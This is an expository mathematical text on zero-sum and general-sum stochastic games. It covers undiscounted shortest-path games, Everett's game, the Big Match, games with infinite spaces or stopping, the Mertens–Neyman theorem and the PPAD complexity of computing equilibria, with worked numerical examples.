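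These assumptions generalize those about paths and cycles in a network. Patek and Bertsekas state them for Markov policies. Yu explains that, given the condition on prolonging pairs, it is enough for the minimizer to have a stationary policy that ends the game against every stationary opponent.

If play can continue forever at zero cost, value iteration can fail to find the optimal cost, even with one player. Suppose the minimizer can either stay in the live state at cost 0 or end the problem at cost −1. The best total cost is −1, but every V ≤ −1 satisfies the equation V = min(V, −1), so value iteration that starts from −5 stays at −5.

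If ending the problem costs 1 instead, the best policy is never to end it. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, study one-player problems whose cycles may have zero or negative cost. They find that value and policy iteration may fail to reach the optimal cost, and that this cost may not satisfy Bellman's equation.

Under their two conditions, Patek and Bertsekas prove that

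- the game has a finite value at every state, and both players can attain it with stationary policies;
- this value is the only solution of V = TV;
- value iteration and policy iteration converge to it.

The local matrix games must also have values, which von Neumann's theorem guarantees when each player has finitely many actions. The minimizer's optimal stationary policy is proper, so in equilibrium the game always ends.

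### The running example without a discount

The running example satisfies both conditions when γ = 1. The minimizer can end the game by playing action 2. The game can go on forever only if both players keep playing action 1, and then the minimizer pays 1 in every round.

The local matrix has rows (1 + V, 0) and (0, 1), so for V above −1 the equation is

V = (1 + V)/(2 + V), or V² + V − 1 = 0.

The value is (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, compared with 0.5616 for γ = 1/2. Both players choose action 1 with probability 1/(2 + V) ≈ 0.382. Starting from 0, value iteration gives 1/2, 3/5, 8/13 and 21/34, whose numerators and denominators are Fibonacci numbers.

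Near the solution, each round of value iteration multiplies the error by about 0.146, so the method converges quickly. But T is not a contraction. For a small positive h, the guesses −1 and −1 + h differ by h, and T turns them into 0 and h/(1 + h). T therefore multiplies the difference by 1/(1 + h), which gets arbitrarily close to 1 as h shrinks, so no single factor below 1 works for every pair of guesses.

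### Monotonicity in place of contraction

The proof cannot rely on a contraction, but T is still monotone, meaning that raising V never lowers TV. Yu gives a proof based on monotonicity and notes that some of its steps resemble those of Patek and Bertsekas. The following sketch uses their two conditions.

For a stationary policy ν of the minimizer, let T_νV be the value when the minimizer plays ν for one round, the maximizer plays a best response, and the game then ends with payoff V at the next state. T_ν is also monotone. The minimizer may have a better choice than ν in the local games, so TV ≤ T_νV, with equality if ν is optimal in those games.

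If ν is proper, applying T_ν repeatedly leads to the same limit from any starting list. After t rounds, the starting list matters only if the game is still going, and the chance of that shrinks to zero as t grows. The limit is the ceiling that ν imposes, and it is the only fixed point of T_ν.

We also need a way to recognize proper policies. Suppose T_νV ≤ V for some list V. Then r + PV ≤ V for every stationary μ, and repeated substitution gives

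r + Pr + … + Pᵗ⁻¹r + PᵗV ≤ V.

The entries of PᵗV stay bounded, so the total payment cannot grow to infinity from any state. By the condition on prolonging pairs, (μ,ν) is not prolonging. Since μ was arbitrary, ν is proper.

**T has at most one fixed point.** Let V = TV and W = TW, and let ν be optimal for the minimizer in the local games built from W. Then T_νW = W, so ν is proper and W is its ceiling. Also, V = TV ≤ T_νV. Applying T_ν repeatedly gives V ≤ T_νⁿV for every n, and T_νⁿV converges to W, so V ≤ W. Exchanging V and W gives W ≤ V, so V = W.

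**T has a fixed point.** Let U be the ceiling of some proper policy ν. Then TU ≤ T_νU = U, so by monotonicity U ≥ TU ≥ T²U ≥ …. The maximizer has a policy with a finite guarantee L, and because L ≤ TL, these lists cannot fall below L. They therefore converge, and since T is continuous, their limit V\* satisfies TV\* = V\*.

In the running example with γ = 1, "always action 2" is a proper policy with a ceiling of 1. The lists that start from 1 fall to 2/3, 5/8 and 13/21, while those that start from 0 rise to 1/2, 3/5 and 8/13. Both sequences approach 0.618.

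**The local strategies form an equilibrium.** Let μ\* and ν\* be optimal in the local games built from V\*. Then ν\* is proper, and the most the maximizer can get against it is V\*. If the minimizer plays a policy ν that ends the game against μ\*, the maximizer gets at least V\*, by the same substitution as in the discounted proof. If ν lets play go on forever, the maximizer's payoff is infinite from every state where this can happen. So μ\* guarantees the maximizer at least V\*.

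Monotonicity also shows that value iteration converges from any starting list. For any c > 0, adding c to every entry of V\* raises the result of T by at most c, so T(V\* + c) ≤ V\* + c. Applying T repeatedly to V\* + c therefore gives a decreasing sequence, which can converge only to the single fixed point, V\*. Starting from V\* − c gives an increasing sequence with the same limit. Any other starting list lies between V\* − c and V\* + c if c is large enough, so its iterates stay between these two sequences and also converge to V\*.

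This argument does not give a convergence rate. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis illustrate the problem with a single player who either pays 1 and stays or pays 2 and ends the game. Here T(V) = min(1 + V, 2), and the value is 2. Starting from −10, the guess rises by 1 per iteration and reaches 2 after 12 iterations. The residual is 1 at both −10 and −100, although the errors are 12 and 102. Unlike in discounted games, the residual therefore does not bound the error.

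Policy iteration here is Hoffman and Karp's method with the roles exchanged. The minimizer improves a policy, and each new list is that policy's ceiling. The method has to start from a proper policy. In the undiscounted running example, starting from "always action 2" gives ceilings of 1, 2/3 and 5/8, but starting from "always action 1" gives an infinite ceiling, and we cannot build a local game from that.

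### Discounted games as the case where play always ends

In its stopping form, a discounted game is a stochastic shortest path game. Play may stop after every round, whatever the players do, and this chance of stopping rules out endless play. No pair of policies is therefore prolonging, so every policy of the minimizer is proper and the condition on prolonging pairs holds trivially. Patek and Bertsekas's theorem thus covers every finite discounted game. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) uses the same reduction for one player and obtains the usual convergence results and error bounds for discounted problems as special cases.

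When every pair of policies ends the game, T is again a contraction, though we may have to measure differences in another way. Suppose state A always leads to state B, and B always leads to the end. Changing the guess at B by 1 changes the result at A by 1, so the largest difference may not shrink. But we can divide the difference at each state by a positive weight w(s) before taking the largest. With w(A) = 2 and w(B) = 1, each application of T at least halves the largest weighted difference.

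A suitable weight in general is the largest expected number of rounds until the end, counting the current one, that any pair of policies can produce. After one round, the expected weight of the next state is at most w(s) − 1. The weighted difference therefore shrinks at least by the factor

1 − 1/w_max,

where w_max is the largest weight. In a discounted game, w(s) = 1/(1−γ) everywhere, and the factor is γ.

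*Should Sports Professionals Consider Their Adversary's Strategy?* (2023), a case study of match play in golf, uses the term "inevitable termination" for games where play always ends, and notes that the two players have symmetric roles in such games. The roles are asymmetric in the general Patek–Bertsekas game because only the minimizer needs to be able to end play.

Zhang and colleagues cite Shapley's paper and Patek's thesis for the existence of a stationary equilibrium in discounted games. Mou and colleagues cite the thesis and a 2015 paper by Perolat and coauthors for existence, the equality of the max-min and min-max values, and the contraction with factor γ. The reduction justifies using results on stochastic shortest path games for existence and the equality, but Shapley had proved both for discounted games 44 years before the thesis, with a shorter argument. The factor γ comes from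 the discount, since undiscounted games that always end generally have a different contraction factor and need a weighted norm. Zhang and colleagues also cite Patek for policy iteration, although Hoffman and Karp published their method three decades earlier.

### Yu's symmetric conditions

Patek and Bertsekas's conditions suit a pursuer and an evader, but Yu considers them restrictive for other games. The minimizer must be able to end play at will, and endless play must always hurt the minimizer. In particular, the minimizer can never collect an unlimited amount by prolonging the game against a fixed stationary policy. Yu replaces the conditions with three that treat the players alike:

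- The minimizer has a stationary policy that keeps the total payment below +∞ from every state, whatever stationary policy the maximizer uses.
- The maximizer has a stationary policy that keeps the total payoff above −∞ from every state, whatever stationary policy the minimizer uses.
- Under every prolonging pair of stationary policies, the total is +∞ or −∞ from at least one starting state.

So each player can avoid an infinite loss, but if play never ends, one of them always suffers one. Every game that satisfies Patek and Bertsekas's conditions also satisfies these, but some games satisfy only these. The following example is a game with one live state.

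| | Minimizer: action 1 | Minimizer: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: action 1** | payoff 1, play stays | payoff 0, the game ends |
| **Maximizer: action 2** | payoff 0, the game ends | payoff −1, play stays |

If both players always choose action 2, the game never ends and the maximizer loses 1 in every round. Patek and Bertsekas's conditions exclude this game because they require endless play to hurt the minimizer, and here it hurts the maximizer. Yu's conditions allow it. Either player can avoid an infinite loss by choosing an action with a fair coin toss in every round, which gives the game a probability of 1/2 of ending in each round.

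The value is 0. In equilibrium, the maximizer always plays action 1, the minimizer always plays action 2, and the game ends at once. The minimizer's policy is not proper, because the maximizer could keep the game going by also playing action 2, though the maximizer's loss would then be infinite. Yu calls such a policy essentially proper, meaning that some reply by the opponent ends the game, and any stationary reply that may prolong it gives the opponent an infinite loss from some state.

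Under these conditions, Yu recovers the earlier results. The equation V = TV has exactly one solution, and both players have optimal stationary policies that are essentially proper. Value iteration converges from any starting point, and policy iteration converges for either player if it starts from an essentially proper policy. In turn-based games, the equilibrium policies can also be deterministic.

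Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze had already found a necessary and sufficient condition for an undiscounted game to have a finite value and stationary optimal policies for both players. Yu's games are a subset of theirs in which V = TV also has a unique solution. Yu's conditions are not necessary for these properties. For example, suppose that all payments are 0 and the game continues only if both players choose action 2. Every policy is then optimal, and 0 is the only solution of V = TV. Yu's conditions exclude this game because, if both players always choose action 2, the game never ends and neither player suffers an infinite loss.

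Yu needed the unique solution to prove that Q-learning converges. This algorithm estimates the values from observed transitions, without using their probabilities. It stores a number Q(s,a,b) for every state and pair of actions. After a transition from s to s′ under actions a and b, it moves Q(s,a,b) a small step towards the observed payment plus the value of the matrix game with entries Q(s′,·,·).

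Earlier proofs covered undiscounted games that always end, and games in which the stored numbers were known to stay bounded. Yu proved that they stay bounded, with probability 1, in every finite game that satisfies the three conditions. The algorithm then converges to the correct numbers even if it updates entries in an irregular order and sometimes uses outdated ones. It must update every entry infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.

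### Everett's game: a value without an equilibrium

Yu uses a game that Everett published in 1957 to show what the conditions exclude. It has one live state and no discount.

| | Minimizer: action 1 | Minimizer: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: action 1** | payoff 1, the game ends | payoff 0, play stays |
| **Maximizer: action 2** | payoff 0, the game ends | payoff 1, the game ends |

The maximizer can never get more than 1 in total, but can get close to 1 by choosing action 2 with a small probability δ in every round. If the minimizer plays action 1, the game ends and the expected payoff is 1−δ. If the minimizer keeps playing action 2, the maximizer eventually plays action 2 as well and gets 1. So this policy guarantees 1−δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, the max-min and min-max values are both 1.

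But no policy guarantees the maximizer exactly 1. If the maximizer never plays action 2, the minimizer can play action 2 forever, and the payoff is 0. If the maximizer plays action 2 with positive probability in some round, the minimizer can play action 2 until that round and then switch to action 1, which brings the expected payoff below 1. The game therefore has a value but no saddle point. It has an ε-equilibrium for every ε between 0 and 1. If the maximizer uses δ = ε and the minimizer always plays action 1, the payoff is 1−ε. The minimizer cannot lower this payoff, and the maximizer can raise it by at most ε.

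The pair that violates the conditions is "always action 1" for the maximizer and "always action 2" for the minimizer. Under this pair, the game never ends and the total is 0, so neither player suffers an infinite loss.

The equation V = TV still gives the right value. The local matrix has rows (1, V) and (0, 1). Its value is 1/(2 − V) when V is below 1 and 1 otherwise, so the only solution is V = 1. At that solution, the rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the maximizer's only optimal strategy in the local game is action 1, but repeating that action forever guarantees nothing.

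The discounted proof fails here. Repeated substitution gives V\* ≤ r + Pr + … + Pᵗ⁻¹r + PᵗV\*, and discounting would make the last term vanish as t grows. In Everett's game, against a minimizer who always plays action 2, the last term stays at 1, but the maximizer never receives that payoff because every actual payment is 0.

Value iteration is also slow. Starting from 0, it gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with an error of 1/(n+1) after n rounds. It takes 99 rounds to reduce the error to 0.01 and 999 to reduce it to 0.001.

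With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the upper right entry of the local matrix becomes γV. The equation is then V = 1/(2 − γV), or γV² − 2V + 1 = 0, and the value is

**V\* = (1 − √(1−γ))/γ.**

For γ = 0.99 this is 10/11, or about 0.909. An exact equilibrium exists again, in which the maximizer plays action 2 with probability 1/11 and the minimizer plays action 1 with probability 1/11. Waiting now reduces the maximizer's payoff, so a very small δ is no longer best.

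In Everett's game, the discounted value approaches the undiscounted one slowly. It is still 0.09 too low at γ = 0.99, and getting within 0.01 takes a γ of about 0.9999. The running example's value at γ = 0.99 is about 0.617, only 0.001 below its undiscounted value. In Everett's game, the maximizer's equilibrium probability of action 2 is 1 − V\*, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Each of these equilibrium policies also guarantees its V\* in the undiscounted game, but their limit is "always action 1", which guarantees 0.

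## Which results survive with infinite spaces, average payoffs or more players?

Shapley's existence theorem covers discounted zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. Each assumption supports a particular step of the proof.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | Every local game has a value, and both players can attain it |
| Finitely many states | Any choice of one local strategy per state is a usable policy |
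| Discount factor below 1 | T is a contraction, and distant payoffs vanish |
| Opposite interests | A local game has only one value, so T gives one answer |

### A one-round game without a value

Von Neumann's theorem does not extend to every game with infinitely many actions. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe gave a counterexample. The maximizer picks a number x and the minimizer a number y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is

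- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2;
- 1 in all other cases.

The minimizer therefore wants to pick a larger number than the maximizer, but by less than 1/2.

The maximizer can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. If y lies strictly between 0 and 1/2, for example, the three payoffs are −1, 1 and 1, which average 1/3. No other y gives a lower average.

No mixed strategy guarantees the maximizer more than 1/3. If the maximizer picks x below 1/2 with probability at most 1/3, the minimizer can reply with y = 1. The payoff is then 1 when x is below 1/2 and at most 0 otherwise, so the average is at most 1/3. If that probability exceeds 1/3, the minimizer can pick y below 1/2 but close enough to it that x < y still has probability above 1/3. The payoff is then −1 when x < y and at most 1 otherwise, so the average is below 1/3.

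The minimizer can hold the payoff to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. No other mixed strategy does better. To show this, we take three replies by the maximizer, 1, 0 and a number just below 1/2, and weight their payoffs by 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. For each y, the total is at least 3/7 if the third number is close enough to 1/2. So against any distribution of y, at least one of the replies earns 3/7 or comes as close to it as we like.

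These weights do not give the maximizer a guarantee, because how close the third number must be to 1/2 depends on the minimizer's distribution. If the maximizer commits first, the third number is fixed, and the minimizer can then cut the average to 1/7 by picking a y between that number and 1/2.

The max-min value is therefore 1/3 and the min-max value is 3/7, so every pair of strategies has a duality gap of at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21. An ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε, so none exists for ε below 1/21, or about 0.048. If the players repeat the game forever with γ = 1/2, both values double, to 2/3 and 6/7, so discounting does not close the gap.

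### Compact action sets and continuous payoffs

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a one-round game has a value in mixed strategies if both action sets are compact and the payoff is upper or lower semicontinuous. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at each point is at least any limit of its values along points approaching it, and lower semicontinuous if its value is at most any such limit.

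The Sion–Wolfe payoff is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. It is 0 on the lines y = x and y = x + 1/2, with −1 on one side of each line and 1 on the other. Changing the payoff on both lines to 1 makes it upper semicontinuous, and the maximizer can guarantee 1 by picking x = 1. Changing it to −1 makes it lower semicontinuous, and the value is 0. The maximizer can guarantee this value by picking x = 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the minimizer can do so by picking y = 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

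A game can also have no value when the action sets are not compact. Suppose each player names a whole number and the player with the larger one wins 1 from the other. Either player can answer any distribution the other commits to with a number that is almost certain to be larger, so the max-min value is −1 and the min-max value is 1.

If the payoff is continuous and the action sets are compact, both players also have optimal mixed strategies. This extends Shapley's proof to games with finitely many states and compact action sets. If the stage payoffs and transition probabilities depend continuously on the actions, so does the payoff in each local game, which therefore has a value and optimal mixed strategies for both players. T is still a contraction, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

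### Infinitely many states

With countably many states and bounded payoffs, little changes. V becomes an infinite list, and the contraction still gives exactly one bounded fixed point.

When the state varies continuously, as a position or a price does, the expected value of the next state is an integral. A policy then has to be measurable, which means roughly that it is regular enough for such integrals to exist. Shapley's proof chooses an optimal strategy in each local game separately, and the resulting policy may not be measurable. Suppose the next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the maximizer's two actions are equally good in every state. Every rule for choosing between them is then optimal state by state. But some sets of numbers have no well-defined length, and if the rule picks action 1 exactly when the state is in such a set, the probability of action 1 in the next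 round is undefined.

Measurable selection theorems give conditions under which the players can avoid this. Ashok Maitra and T. Parthasarathy proved in 1970 that a discounted zero-sum game has a value, and both players have optimal stationary policies, if the state and action spaces are compact metric spaces and the payoffs and transitions are continuous. The transitions need only be weakly continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or the actions changes the expected value of any continuous function of the next state only slightly. T then maps continuous functions to continuous functions, so V\* is continuous, and the players can choose their local strategies measurably.

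In *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024) approximate a game with infinite spaces by a finite game that a computer can work with. They divide the state space into small cells, average the payoffs and transition probabilities over each cell, and replace the action sets with finite grids. Players can then use an equilibrium of the finite game in the original game by playing the same action probabilities at every state in a cell. For any ε > 0, these policies form an ε-equilibrium of the original game if the division is fine enough.

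For zero-sum games, weak continuity is enough because the value function is continuous. In general-sum games, the players' value functions may jump, so Saldi and colleagues require setwise continuity, under which the expected value of every bounded measurable function varies continuously. A robot that moves from position x to exactly x + a satisfies weak continuity but not setwise continuity, because the probability that it lands to the right of a wall jumps from 0 to 1 as a changes. If the robot's movements include random noise with a continuous density, this probability changes continuously.

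### Changing discount factors and the option to stop

The discount factor can vary, but the contraction needs it to stay below some bound less than 1. In *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, from November 2026, the factor α(x) depends on the current state x and never exceeds a bound ᾱ < 1. Each payoff is multiplied by the product of the factors of all states visited before it.

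Either player may also end the game at the start of a round. If the maximizer stops, alone or at the same time as the minimizer, the final payoff is g₁(x). If only the minimizer stops, it is g₂(x). Let (LV)(x) be the value of the local game at x, with α(x) in place of γ. The fixed-point equation becomes

**V(x) = max{ g₁(x), min{ g₂(x), (LV)(x) } }.**

The minimizer stops if continuing would give a payoff above g₂(x), and the maximizer stops if the payoff would otherwise be below g₁(x). Applying the same cap and floor to two numbers cannot move them further apart, so the new map is still a contraction.

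If the minimizer in the running example may stop by paying 0.5, and the maximizer may stop and receive 0, the value of the live state falls from 0.5616 to 0.5. With V = 0.5, continuing is worth 5/9, which is more than 0.5, so the minimizer stops at once. If the minimizer had to pay 0.6 to stop, it would never do so.

The theorem allows countably many states and payoffs that are unbounded across states. It requires each state x to have a weight w(x) ≥ 1 such that every payoff at x is at most a fixed multiple of w(x) in absolute value, and the expected weight of the next state is at most m times w(x), where mᾱ < 1. The map is then a contraction with factor mᾱ if we weight differences as we did for undiscounted games that always end. The action sets must also be compact, and the payoffs, transition probabilities and expected weight must be continuous in the actions. Under these conditions, the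 game has a value and an equilibrium in which both players' actions and stopping decisions depend only on the current state.

To compute an ε-equilibrium, the method also needs finite action sets, and g₁ and g₂ may differ in only finitely many states. Wherever they agree, the value equals the common stopping payoff, so no computation is necessary. The method has three steps:

1. Start from V = g₁ and apply the map repeatedly. The guesses rise towards the true value, and the error is at most ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) times the largest change in the last round. Continue until this bound is at most ᾱ(1−ᾱ)ε/6.
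2. Let the maximizer stop wherever g₁ ≥ V − ε/4, and the minimizer wherever g₂ ≤ V + ε/4.
3. Elsewhere, let both players use optimal strategies of the local games built from V, which linear programs supply.

The stopping tolerance costs each player at most ε/4 and the error in V at most ᾱε/6, so each player's loss is below ε.

The paper applies this to a contract between a client who submits tasks and a provider who processes them. The number of unfinished tasks has no upper limit, and the discount factor rises with it from 0.80 towards 0.92. With seven or more unfinished tasks, the termination payment is the same whoever ends the contract, so only seven states need computing. After 49 rounds, the error in the value is below 0.000001. In the resulting 0.0001-equilibrium, the client ends the contract when at most two or at least seven tasks remain. The provider ends it when at least six remain,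 so the contract continues only with three, four or five.

Yu, Guo and Xia (2021), in *Zero-Sum Semi-Markov Games with State-Action-Dependent Discount Factors*, let the time between decisions be random and the discount rate depend on both the state and the actions. They assume that the rate is at least α₀ > 0 and that each wait lasts longer than some θ > 0 with probability at least δ > 0. The expected discount factor over one wait is then at most 1 − δ + δe^(−α₀θ), which is below 1 and replaces γ in the contraction. With further conditions on the payoffs and transitions, the game has a value and optimal stationary policies, even on continuous state spaces.

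### The Big Match

When the payoff is the long-run average per round, there is no discount factor to make T a contraction. A value can then exist without an equilibrium, as with undiscounted total payoffs. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957.

| | Minimizer: action 1 | Minimizer: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: stop** | payoff 1 now and in every later round | payoff 0 now and in every later round |
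| **Maximizer: continue** | payoff 0, play stays | payoff 1, play stays |

The maximizer wants to stop in a round when the minimizer plays action 1, but gets only one attempt. The discounted game has value 1/2 for every γ when the weights of all rounds are scaled to add up to 1. In each round, it is optimal for the minimizer to toss a fair coin and for the maximizer to stop with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ), which is 1/3 for γ = 1/2 and about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99.

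The fair coin also holds the long-run average to 1/2, but no stationary policy guarantees the maximizer anything above 0. If the maximizer stops with positive probability in every round, the minimizer can always play action 2, and play eventually stops with payoff 0. If the maximizer never stops, the minimizer can always play action 1, and every payoff is 0.

Letting the stopping probability depend on the round does not help either. For any such policy, the probability of stopping after round n shrinks to zero as n grows. The minimizer can therefore play action 2 up to some large round n and action 1 afterwards. If the maximizer stops by round n, the payoff is 0 from then on. If not, the maximizer almost certainly never stops and gets 0 in every later round.

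To do better, the maximizer has to respond to the minimizer's past actions. Blackwell and Ferguson found a way in 1968, and Renault gives a short proof. Let m be the number of times the minimizer has played action 2 minus the number of times the minimizer has played action 1, and fix a whole number M. In each round, the maximizer stops with probability

**1/(m + M + 1)².**

The maximizer rarely risks stopping when the minimizer has mostly played action 2, because continuing has earned high payoffs. If the minimizer has mostly played action 1, the maximizer has earned little and stopping is likely to give a high payoff, so the maximizer stops with higher probability. This probability reaches 1 at m = −M.

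Whatever the minimizer does, the expected average over the first n rounds is at least

M/(2(M+1)) − M/(2n).

The proof assigns the maximizer a payoff of 1/2 for each round before play stops. Since m never falls below −M, action 2 has occurred at least (t − M)/2 times in the first t of these rounds. The actual payoffs therefore fall short of the assigned ones by at most M/2 in total, which gives the term M/(2n).

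We still have to show that the expected credit in each round, counting 1 or 0 once play has stopped, is at least M/(2(M+1)). This follows by induction. If the minimizer begins with action 1, the maximizer either stops and gets 1, or continues with the same rule and M − 1 in place of M. The expected credit is then at least

1/(M+1)² + [1 − 1/(M+1)²]·(M−1)/(2M) = M/(2(M+1)).

If the minimizer starts with action 2, stopping gives 0 and continuing leads to M + 1, and the sum is again M/(2(M+1)). With M = 9, the guarantee is 0.45 − 4.5/n, or 0.4455 after 1,000 rounds.

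A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2, but no policy guarantees exactly 1/2. A maximizer who never stops gets 0 against a minimizer who always plays action 1. Under any other policy, there is an earliest round in which the maximizer stops with positive probability after some sequence of the minimizer's actions. The minimizer can play that sequence, then action 2 in that round, and choose between the two actions with a fair coin in every later round. The payoff is 0 if the maximizer stops in that round, and the expected average payoff is 1/2 if play continues, so the overall expectation is below 1/2.

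The number of memory states needed to track m exactly grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) cites near-optimal strategies for the Big Match that use only (log n)^O(1) memory states up to round n, as long as the player also knows the round number. It then reduces the memory needed for finite games in general.

### Mertens and Neyman's theorem

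Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a value for the long-run average. Let v(s) be the limit of the rescaled discounted value at state s as γ approaches 1. For every ε > 0, there are a policy for each player and a number N such that, from every starting state s and in every game of more than N rounds,

- the maximizer's policy earns an average of at least v(s) − ε against every opponent;
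- the minimizer's policy keeps the average to at most v(s) + ε against every opponent.

The same policies also work for infinite play, even if the average payoff never converges. Players can use them without knowing how many rounds the game will last. Renault notes that the policies are also nearly optimal in every discounted game with γ close enough to 1.

Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg had proved earlier that the limit v exists. The conditions for optimal stationary policies are finitely many polynomial inequalities in γ, the action probabilities and the values. They deduced from this that, for γ near 1, each rescaled value is a power series in (1−γ)^(1/k) for some whole number k. The value can therefore change quickly near γ = 1, but the total of its changes remains finite.

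Mertens and Neyman's policies use this fact. In each stretch of play, the player uses an optimal policy of a discounted game, but keeps adjusting the discount factor γ. In Renault's version, the player compares every payoff with the discounted value of the next state. The player moves γ closer to 1 after high payoffs, becoming more patient, and lowers it after low payoffs, putting more weight on immediate payoffs. The adjustments are small enough that the player loses little from changes in γ, and the discounted value of the current state stays, on average, close to v(s) or above it. Blackwell and Ferguson's method follows the same pattern, since a more patient player would choose a lower stopping probability.

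### General-sum games

When the players' interests are not strictly opposed, Shapley's contraction argument can fail even if the game is finite and discounted. The local game at some state may have equilibria with different payoffs, as Nash's coordination game does, and then T is not well defined at that state.

Equilibria in stationary policies exist all the same. Fink and Masayuki Takahashi proved this in the 1960s for finite discounted games with any number of players. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* gives a proof with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For each player, state s and action a, let G(s,a) be the gain from playing a once and then returning to the current policy, or 0 if there is no gain. The proof changes the probability π(a|s) to

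**[π(a|s) + G(s,a)] / [1 + Σ_b G(s,b)].**

This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point, a combination of policies that it leaves unchanged. If some gain were positive there, the denominator would exceed 1, and every action the player uses in that state would need a positive gain to keep its probability. That is impossible, because the actions in use cannot all earn more than their average. So no gain is positive, and by the one-action test the policies form an equilibrium.

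If both players in the running example choose their actions by tossing fair coins, the maximizer gains 1/14 by playing action 1 once, and the map raises p from 1/2 to 8/15. The minimizer gains 1/14 by playing action 2 once, so the map lowers q from 1/2 to 7/15. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map has a fixed point, but not that applying the map repeatedly leads to one.

However, Nash's example showed that these equilibria need not have the same value or be interchangeable. Saldi and colleagues cite examples of discounted general-sum games that have continuous state spaces and no stationary equilibrium.

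A zero-sum game with three or more players need not have a single value or interchangeable equilibria. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs.

### How hard general-sum equilibria are to compute

The complexity results use PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. In a typical example, a short program describes a very large network of one-way links, with at most one link into each node and one out of it. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where some path begins or ends. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that these results are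 about finding an equilibrium, not deciding a yes-or-no question.

*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* proves that it is PPAD-complete to find a stationary policy for each player such that no player can gain more than 1/L at any state by deviating. L is given in binary, so adding a few digits to the input can require far greater accuracy. Hardness follows from games with one state and γ = 0, because finding an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game is already PPAD-complete. The new part of the proof establishes membership in PPAD by showing that an approximate fixed point of the map above is an approximate equilibrium and that finding such a fixed point is in PPAD.

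In general-sum games, finding an approximate equilibrium can be hard even when the required accuracy is fixed. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, for some fixed ε > 0, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium at every state is PPAD-hard, even with two players, γ = 1/2 and turn-based play. The error ε is measured on total payoffs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Only one player acts at each state of a turn-based game, so the difficulty comes from the links between states rather than from a matrix game at any one state. The proof builds a game that imitates a circuit. The probability of an action in one state represents the value of a node, and the players' incentives force these probabilities to approximately satisfy the circuit's rules. Zero-sum turn-based games, by contrast, have an equilibrium in deterministic policies.

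If we require the bound only on average over the starting states, the problem is PPAD-hard for an accuracy of c/|S|, where c is a constant. For a fixed accuracy, hardness depends on the unproved "PCP for PPAD" conjecture.

The difficulty remains under a weaker solution concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. Here a mediator draws a joint action for the players, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. Linear programming finds these equilibria efficiently in matrix games, but in turn-based games they are no easier to find than Nash equilibria, because only one player's action matters at each state, so the mediator has no simultaneous choices to correlate.

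*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing these equilibria stays PPAD-complete even if one player controls all transitions. This holds for two players with two actions each and any fixed γ with 1/16 ≤ γ < 1, when a fixed accuracy is required at every state. The corresponding zero-sum games can be solved with a single linear program.

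The hardness depends on requiring the mediator's recommendations to be stationary. Farina and colleagues note that learning algorithms can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium of another kind in games with a single controller. In this equilibrium, the players draw one shared random number before play and then follow stationary policies that depend on it. For general discounted games, Daskalakis and colleagues let the recommendations depend on the round, which allows backward induction to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Players who do not know the game can learn such an equilibrium from about |S|³A/((1−γ)¹⁰ε³) plays, ignoring constants and logarithms, where A is the largest number of actions available to any player.
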